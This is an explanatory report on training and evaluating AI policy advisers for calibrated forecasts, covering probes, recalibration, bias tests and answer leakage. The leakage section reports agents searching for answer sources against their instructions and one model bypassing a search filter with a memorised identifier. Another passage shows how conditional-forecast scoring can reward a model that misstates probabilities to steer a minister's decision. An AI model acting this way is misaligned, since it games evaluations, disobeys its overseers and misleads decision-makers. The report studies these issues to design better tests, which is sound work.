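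The main test used an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. When its stated confidence was about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. But the probe was no better at ranking forecasts. Given one right forecast and one wrong one, both methods assigned higher confidence to the right one about 76% of the time.

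A probe helped more with GLM-4.5-Air, a general model that the researchers left unchanged, reducing its calibration error from 0.255 to 0.102 and raising its ranking accuracy from 69% to 78%. Forecasting training may have already taught the other model to state most of what a probe could find, but this is only a guess, because both the models and the probes differed.

Probes can also help check whether a model's written reasons match what influenced it. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 79% of those cases, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast. When the researchers made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, it gave its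 usual answer 67% of the time, with nearly the same confidence. So even if an AI adviser sets out a causal model and states a well-calibrated probability, the probability may not come from the causal model.

### Correcting confidence afterwards

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's stated probabilities to fit its record, without changing the model itself. If events it assigns a 90% probability happen 70% of the time, the adjustment turns 90% into 70%. Platt scaling, a common method, does this with a curve that has only two adjustable numbers.

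*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) applied a recalibration curve to Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions. Calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.034, and the Brier score fell from 0.146 to 0.129. Ranking accuracy stayed at 72.3% because the curve never changes the order of the forecasts.

In the first section's table, adviser C sorted questions well but said only 100% or 0%. Recalibration would turn C into B, who sorted them the same way but said 90% or 30%. Adviser D said 100% or 0% at random, so recalibration could only turn D into A, who said 60% every time. Improving the sorting requires more information. Dai and colleagues added some by training a small language model on human forecasts and outcomes to adjust each forecast based on the question's wording. This raised Claude's ranking accuracy to 74.2%.

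A correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Dai and colleagues took corrections fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket and applied them to 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. They also tested the model from *Future-as-Label*, which began as Qwen3-32B.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | Calibration error, Metaculus and Polymarket | Brier score, Kalshi | Calibration error, Kalshi |
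|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Trained on resolved questions | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| With Dai and colleagues' adjustment | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On Kalshi, both Platt scaling and training on resolved questions made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse, and worse than always saying 50%. On the other two platforms, a more flexible recalibration method matched the trained model's Brier score of 0.137. Much of the training's benefit there may have come from adjusting the model's confidence, with little improvement in its knowledge of events.

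### Why policy is harder

Most forecasting questions are about what will happen, but a policy adviser has to estimate what an action would cause. Research on forecasting agents often treats the two as separate subjects. For example, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) excludes studies that estimate the effects of past actions.

A model can be perfectly calibrated about outcomes and still be wrong about the effects of a policy. Suppose governments usually raise housing allowances when rents are already climbing. Rents then rise in 80% of cases, but they would have risen just as often without the increase in allowances. A model trained on the outcomes learns to predict 80%, and the Brier score rewards that forecast. A minister who takes the forecast as a reason not to raise the allowance has been misled, because raising it had no effect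 on rents.

Policies also produce few outcomes, and each outcome depends partly on luck. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a die. The right probability of rolling a six is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward. Levy tested the effect of such luck using school mathematics problems with answers from 25 to 75. In one version, Levy trained the model on a random 0 or 100 instead of the true answer, which set the percentage chance of drawing 100. One run ended up closer to the results of training on the true answers, and another closer to those of training on no answers at all. Luck averages out over thousands of market questions, but a country may reform its housing allowance only once in ten years.

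Levy reduced the noise by training a small model to match market prices on 512 Polymarket questions, and the model came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. For policy advice, the equivalent would be training on expert opinion, which produces another consensus adviser. A developer could also train the forecaster on marks from a language model. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes agents trained this way, using marks based on a rubric. These marks are available immediately, but Turtel and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge with no more information than the forecaster can pass on its own biases.

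A scoring rule also can't determine which values a recommendation should reflect. Jeffrey's skater should stay off the ice if a soaking would be bad enough, even if the ice will probably hold. Developers can train the model's probabilities on outcomes and have it base its recommendations on those probabilities and the client's stated aims. If they reward recommendations that raters like, the model will learn the raters' aims instead.

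### Substitutes for missing outcomes

Randomised trials measure effects without the confounding in the rent example. Training can penalise the squared gap between the predicted and measured effects, which is smallest on average when the model gives its mean estimate of the effect. Vivalt's test included 3,068 effects, compared with the 5,120 questions used for *Future-as-Label*, but those effects came from only 39 papers. If errors within a paper had a correlation of 0.5, the 3,068 effects would provide about as much information as 77 independent outcomes. EconCausal covers far more papers, but newer models were probably trained on many of them. Most trials also leave wages, prices and expectations in the wider economy unchanged, so even a model trained on many of them could become well calibrated about pilots and remain overconfident about national policies.

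Conditional forecasts cover national policies directly. The model forecasts what will happen under each option, and the developer scores the forecast for the option the government chooses. This can reward dishonesty if the forecasts influence the choice. Suppose a minister adopts whichever reform the model rates more likely to succeed. Reform A has a 60% chance and reform B has 5%. If the model reports this, the minister adopts A and the model's expected loss is 0.24. If the model instead reports no chance for A and 5% for B, the minister adopts B and the expected loss is about 0.05. The developer never scores the false forecast about A.

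Training on past decisions prevents this manipulation, because the model could not have influenced them, but it brings back the confounding. Choosing options by lottery would solve both problems. If every option has a known chance of being chosen, and the developer divides each score by that chance, honest forecasts again give the best expected score. Governments seldom choose national policies by lottery, but they could use one to decide which towns adopt a policy first.

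An adviser who states a mechanism can also make predictions about its parts. One who expects a housing allowance to raise rents could forecast how many recipients will move within six months and how many homes builders will start within a year. In Finland, the forecast about tenants would have failed early, and the reward would have corrected that assumption without penalising a correct one about supply. The model shouldn't choose which predictions count, because it could earn an excellent score by predicting the obvious. Stating 99% for something that is 99% likely brings an average penalty of only 0.01. An adviser could also be right about every part and still be wrong about the total, because the mechanism may leave something out.

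To discourage political bias, a developer could show the model matched pairs of invented studies. The studies in each pair would have the same design and sample size, but one would favour government intervention and the other the market. The developer would deduct points if the model gave more weight to one than the other.

The two claims in each pair have to be equally well supported. Suppose the evidence supports one claim at 80% and the other at 50%, and the developer adds the squared difference between the two stated probabilities to the Brier losses. The model then does best by stating 70% and 60%, so the penalty creates a false balance. Invented studies avoid this because the developer controls the evidence. For real findings, penalising a surplus of mistakes in one political direction, like the error tilt that Lee and colleagues measured, would be safer than requiring equal confidence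 in both sides.

### Whether the training carries over

None of the experiments above trained a model on the effects of policies, so an AI policy adviser would depend on calibration learned from other kinds of questions. Some of it does carry over. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting training improved calibration on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, and RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on tasks outside its training. But the model from *Future-as-Label* became less reliable than its untrained version when the questions came from a third prediction market instead of the original two. Moving from elections and share prices to the effects of a rent cap is a much larger change.

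The forecaster in Sarfati and colleagues' main test also gave mixed results on unfamiliar questions. On sports questions, its calibration error was 0.089, about the same as on its usual test. On questions from the news outlet Al Jazeera, the error nearly doubled to 0.178, and ranking accuracy fell from 76% to 59%, not far above chance. The probe, which reads confidence from inside the model, had a calibration error of 0.140 on the Al Jazeera questions, so it only partly solved the problem.

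Xu and colleagues list keeping models calibrated when conditions change as an open problem in research on forecasting agents. A model could therefore learn to give careful probabilities when a prompt looks like a forecasting question, but go back to hedging or guessing when a minister asks whether to cap rents.

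## Testing whether an adviser's confidence is earned

A developer who trains a model on elections and share prices still has to find out whether it gives careful probabilities about rent caps. Common tests of how often a model agrees with experts, or of whether it treats both political sides alike, can't measure this.

### Agreement and even-handedness

Scoring advisers by how often they agree with most experts can rank an adviser who is always right below one who copies the majority. Suppose experts hold a majority view on 100 yes-or-no questions, and later evidence shows that the majority was wrong on 10. An adviser who copies the majority scores 100%. An adviser who was right every time scores 90%, and so does one who contradicted the majority on 10 questions picked at random.

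The same problem affects tests with a much better reference than a poll. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConBench, a set of 9,214 health questions with answers marked against Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence from many medical studies. The F1 score combines how many of the agent's facts the review supports with how many of the review's facts the agent covers. Submitting the review's own conclusion scores 0.95 out of 1, while an agent that found a real mistake in the review would lose points for it. This matters less in medicine, where the reviewers have weighed the trials, than in economics, where the reference is often a poll.

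Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the even-handedness test whose rubric Amayuelas and colleagues later followed. The test uses 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, many of which call for an argument or a persuasive essay. A grading model compares the two responses in each pair for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%.

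Some prompts ask for an opinion or an evaluation of the evidence, which is closer to advice. But the grader compares the replies only with each other, not with a policy's actual effects. A model would get full marks for arguing equally well that rent caps increase building and that they reduce it. Grok 4's 96% is also surprising given Pradhan and colleagues' study, in which a later version of Grok pressed its own position on users more than any other model.

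Vague answers can pass too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes accepted pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with questions more like those people ask. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model deducts points for personal political opinions and one-sided coverage, among other things. Coverage counts as one-sided only where several legitimate views exist, so the grader must first classify the question as settled or open. If it classifies the effect of a housing allowance as open, a firm and correct forecast could lose points.

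### What a better test would contain

The tester needs outcomes that no adviser could have looked up. Researchers who have finished a trial but not published it could give the results to an independent tester, who would show the advisers only the plan. Vivalt's test came close to this. The tester should also remove from the plan any statement of what the researchers expected to find, and should have a panel of economists forecast the same results to provide a dated consensus to compare the advisers with. A share of votes is not a probability, so the tester would convert it using the panel's record. If 80% majorities have been right 70% of the time, an 80% majority counts as a 70% probability.

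New results will probably contain few upsets, so a second set of questions should consist of cases in which evidence overturned a recorded majority view. These cases alone would favour an adviser who always disagrees with the majority, so each needs a partner in which the evidence upheld the majority, matched for subject, date, size of majority and quality of study. The adviser states how likely the majority is to be right in each case, and the tester counts how often the upheld majority gets the higher figure, with a tie counting as half. An adviser who gives every majority the same figure, whether high, low or 50%, will get half the pairs right. Only an adviser who can tell which majorities are more likely to be wrong will do better.

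Success on these pairs would not by itself justify following the adviser's dissents. Suppose majorities are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and an adviser dissents from 60% of the wrong majorities and 15% of the right ones. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong majorities, the adviser is right 72.5% of the time and the majority 50%. But when only 10% of majorities are wrong, the adviser is right 82.5% of the time and the majority 90%. To beat the majority in that case, the adviser's rate of dissent must be more than nine times as high when the majority is wrong as when the majority is right.

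The tester also needs equal numbers of findings that favour government intervention and findings that favour the market. An adviser who always backs one side then scores 50%, and one who errs more often in one direction is less accurate on one group than on the other. The tester should tell every adviser that the groups are equal in size. Otherwise, advisers who know which side is usually right could lean towards it and produce the same difference in accuracy, as may have happened in Lee and colleagues' data.

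Calibration and resolution need separate scores because a bad Brier score can come from ignorance or overconfidence, and a developer can correct overconfidence afterwards. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked models how likely cancer trials were to run to completion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 obtained by using the completion rate of earlier trials as the forecast for every trial. Recalibration improved the model's score to 0.148, so it could tell likely completions from unlikely ones, at least on those trials.

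The adviser should also write out a mechanism and forecast each of its steps. For example, an adviser who expects tenants to bid 50 cents of each extra euro of housing allowance, and 80% of that to go into higher rents, should forecast a rent rise of 40 cents. The tester can then add a survey showing that tenants bid only 10 cents, and check whether the forecast drops to 8 cents. If it stays near 40, the adviser isn't using the written mechanism to make the forecast.

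Finally, the tester should ask each question as a user who mentions voting left, as one who mentions voting right, and as one who mentions neither. OpenAI rightly says that a model may mirror the user's tone, but that the slant of a prompt shouldn't change its reasoning or facts. A recommendation may reasonably change with what a user wants for tenants or taxpayers, but the probability that rents will rise should stay the same. Some variation is harmless, since a typical forecast moved by about two percentage points when Fezzi repeated identical prompts, but a consistent ten-point difference between left-leaning and right-leaning users would be a failure.

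### How many questions it takes

Suppose an adviser is right on 70% of the findings that favour one political side and 60% of those that favour the other. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power), and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists (its significance level). These requirements correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the bell curve. The number of findings needed on each side is

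*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks. It falls when two advisers answer the same questions, because both then face the same easy and hard ones. It also falls when the tester scores probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. The last two rows of the table use the advisers from the first section. A always said 60%, B sorted questions well and was calibrated, and C sorted them as B did but said only 100% or 0%.

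| What the tester wants to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 70% against 60% accuracy, different questions | 353 in each group |
| 70% against 65% accuracy, different questions | about 1,370 in each group |
| 70% against 60% accuracy, same questions, exactly one adviser right on 20% of them | about 155 |
| B's better Brier score than A's (0.15 against 0.24) | about 52 |
| C's overconfidence compared with B (0.20 against 0.15) | about 130 |

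Real advisers will usually differ less than A and B do. Even so, each trial gives far more information when advisers state probabilities than when they answer yes or no.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. If errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.5, each paper counts as at most two independent questions, so the political comparison would need at least 177 papers on each side, while Vivalt had 39 in total.

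The market-friendly group would fill slowest. Only 371 of EconCausal's 10,490 findings were cases where the two political sides expected different results and the market side was right. At that rate, a tester would need about 10,000 new findings, from some 2,500 papers, to collect 353 such cases. A test of overall accuracy could start almost at once, but a good test of political lean would take years unless researchers ran more trials on contested questions.

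### How answers leak

Fezzi's audit shows how a large test can include clues to the outcomes. It covered 675 late-stage cancer trials, and each description included the number of patients enrolled. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number with the actual one, which is lower for trials that stop early, so the number reflects the outcome even though it looks like part of the design. Median enrolment was 296 for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones. Given one completed and one stopped trial, the ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone ranked the completed one higher 75.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a statistical model that used all the fields.

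A policy test would have the same flaw if it described a job scheme by the number of people the scheme reached, when the budget had allowed for twice as many.

The models had also memorized many of the trials. When Fezzi gave them only a trial's design, without its title or enrolment, they returned its exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. They forecast almost as well from the number and title alone as from the full description. The table shows how often each model ranked a completed trial above a stopped one with enrolment removed, where guessing would score 50%.

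| Model | 675 older trials | 136 trials whose final status appeared from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.8% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.6% | 57.4% |

Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the newer trials differ from the older ones in other ways. It also doesn't seem to explain why Claude did best. Claude's training ran until June 2026 and GPT-5.5's until December 2025, so only Claude could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the newer trials. Claude led GPT-5.5 by one percentage point on those 93 trials, and by 24 points on the 43 whose outcomes neither could have seen. The 24-point lead is very uncertain because only nine of those 43 trials had stopped, but if Claude's lead came from memory, it should have been larger on the 93.

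Choosing questions by publication date would not have caught the problem. Claude named 66% of the trials whose results appeared from 2025 onwards, about the same share as for older ones, because the trials themselves had been public for years. Economists' working papers can also circulate long before a journal publishes them. A model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its developer's stated training cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

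An agent with web access can find the answers during the test itself. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung describes finding in the SciConBench logs that agents were searching for the Cochrane reviews against their instructions. Jung and colleagues then filtered out those reviews, pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results newer than the review in question. The best agent's score fell from 0.508 to 0.337, and every other system tested lost between 0.02 and 0.172. Some of the loss could come from blocking useful pages, but in a manual check, about 93% of the blocked material leaked the answer.

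DeepSeek-V4-Pro bypassed the filter by using a review's identifier, which it had memorised, to fetch the article from another database. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) recommends making all agents search the same isolated collection of documents and publishing their searches. For policy questions, testing agents on sealed results would be safer still, because an agent can't fetch a paper that isn't online.

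### Replaying old disputes

Sealed results can't show how an adviser would have handled the Phillips curve, because every current model's training data includes how that dispute ended. Telling a model to ignore what it learned doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only information available before 2023. The models still did better on questions whose outcomes were in their training data than on questions about later events. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics.

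The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose training had stopped in September. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the leak, because models trained to reason step by step kept nearly 99% of their written reasoning free of later facts but still had a larger remaining gap than the other models.

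Several groups have instead trained models only on text from before a given date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. The model predicted descriptions of events after 1930 less well than descriptions of earlier events, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, as expected if its training data contained nothing about them. But some later text got into the data. An earlier version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the current version can give some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would spoil a replay of the 1930s disputes over public spending.

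Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care in *A Language Model from 1913*. When they trained their model to follow instructions, they required nearly every word of the sample answers to come from a source passage written before 1913. An early cutoff date makes a model less capable, however. Before the instruction training, their model got 43.3% on a set of easy school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 77.4%.

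Replaying the Phillips curve dispute would require a model whose training data ends around 1966. *GPT-1964* has nearly the right cutoff, but its developer warns that it is "mostly useless" because it was trained on too many newspapers and produces only newspaper-style text.

More recent disputes look more promising. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and saved a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. They say that excluding later text reduces performance very little. That seems to understate the loss, since the 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. They suggest using such models to simulate how people would respond to reforms, though they apply their own to share returns. The 2014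 version could at least try to forecast the result of Finland's 2015 housing reform without already knowing it.

These models could help compare training methods, though none could stand in for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. A researcher could train two copies of the same date-limited model, one to match the experts of its time and the other to predict outcomes already known by then, and ask both about later policies. Both copies would be weak, so the method that did better might not be the best one for a much stronger model. But neither copy would know how disputes over those policies ended. Because the researcher would know, they might pick mostly disputes that the experts lost, which is a reason to keep the matched pairs.

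### What each side should accept as defeat

The 364 economists and the monetarists could argue for decades because neither side had agreed in advance what would prove it wrong. Before the tester sees the results, supporters of each kind of adviser should agree on what would prove them wrong.

Supporters of consensus answers should concede if a committed adviser's Brier score on new results is clearly better than the panel's and the adviser's dissents would improve on the majority view, given how often majorities actually fail. If majorities fail one time in ten, the dissents must pass the nine-to-one mark. The supporters would have chosen the panel beforehand, so they couldn't object that the tester had asked the wrong experts.

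Supporters of committing to one causal model should concede if their adviser scores no better than the panel on new results, or gets only about half of the matched pairs right. A few spectacular dissents shouldn't change that conclusion, and neither should a persuasive mechanism if its intermediate forecasts failed.

An adviser who weighs several models has to forecast better than both the panel and the single model chosen in advance as the best. If the adviser does worse than the single model, the extra models added work without improving the forecasts. If the adviser's probabilities all stay near the overall average, their resolution will be close to zero, and supporters should admit that the adviser was hedging.

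Whatever its method, an adviser should fail if its probabilities follow the user's politics or its mistakes clearly favour one political side.

Both sides also have to agree on the number of questions, because a small test will often miss a real difference. With 100 findings in each group instead of 353, a tester would detect the difference between 70% and 60% accuracy only about a third of the time. A committed adviser that failed to beat the panel in a test that small could still be the more accurate of the two.
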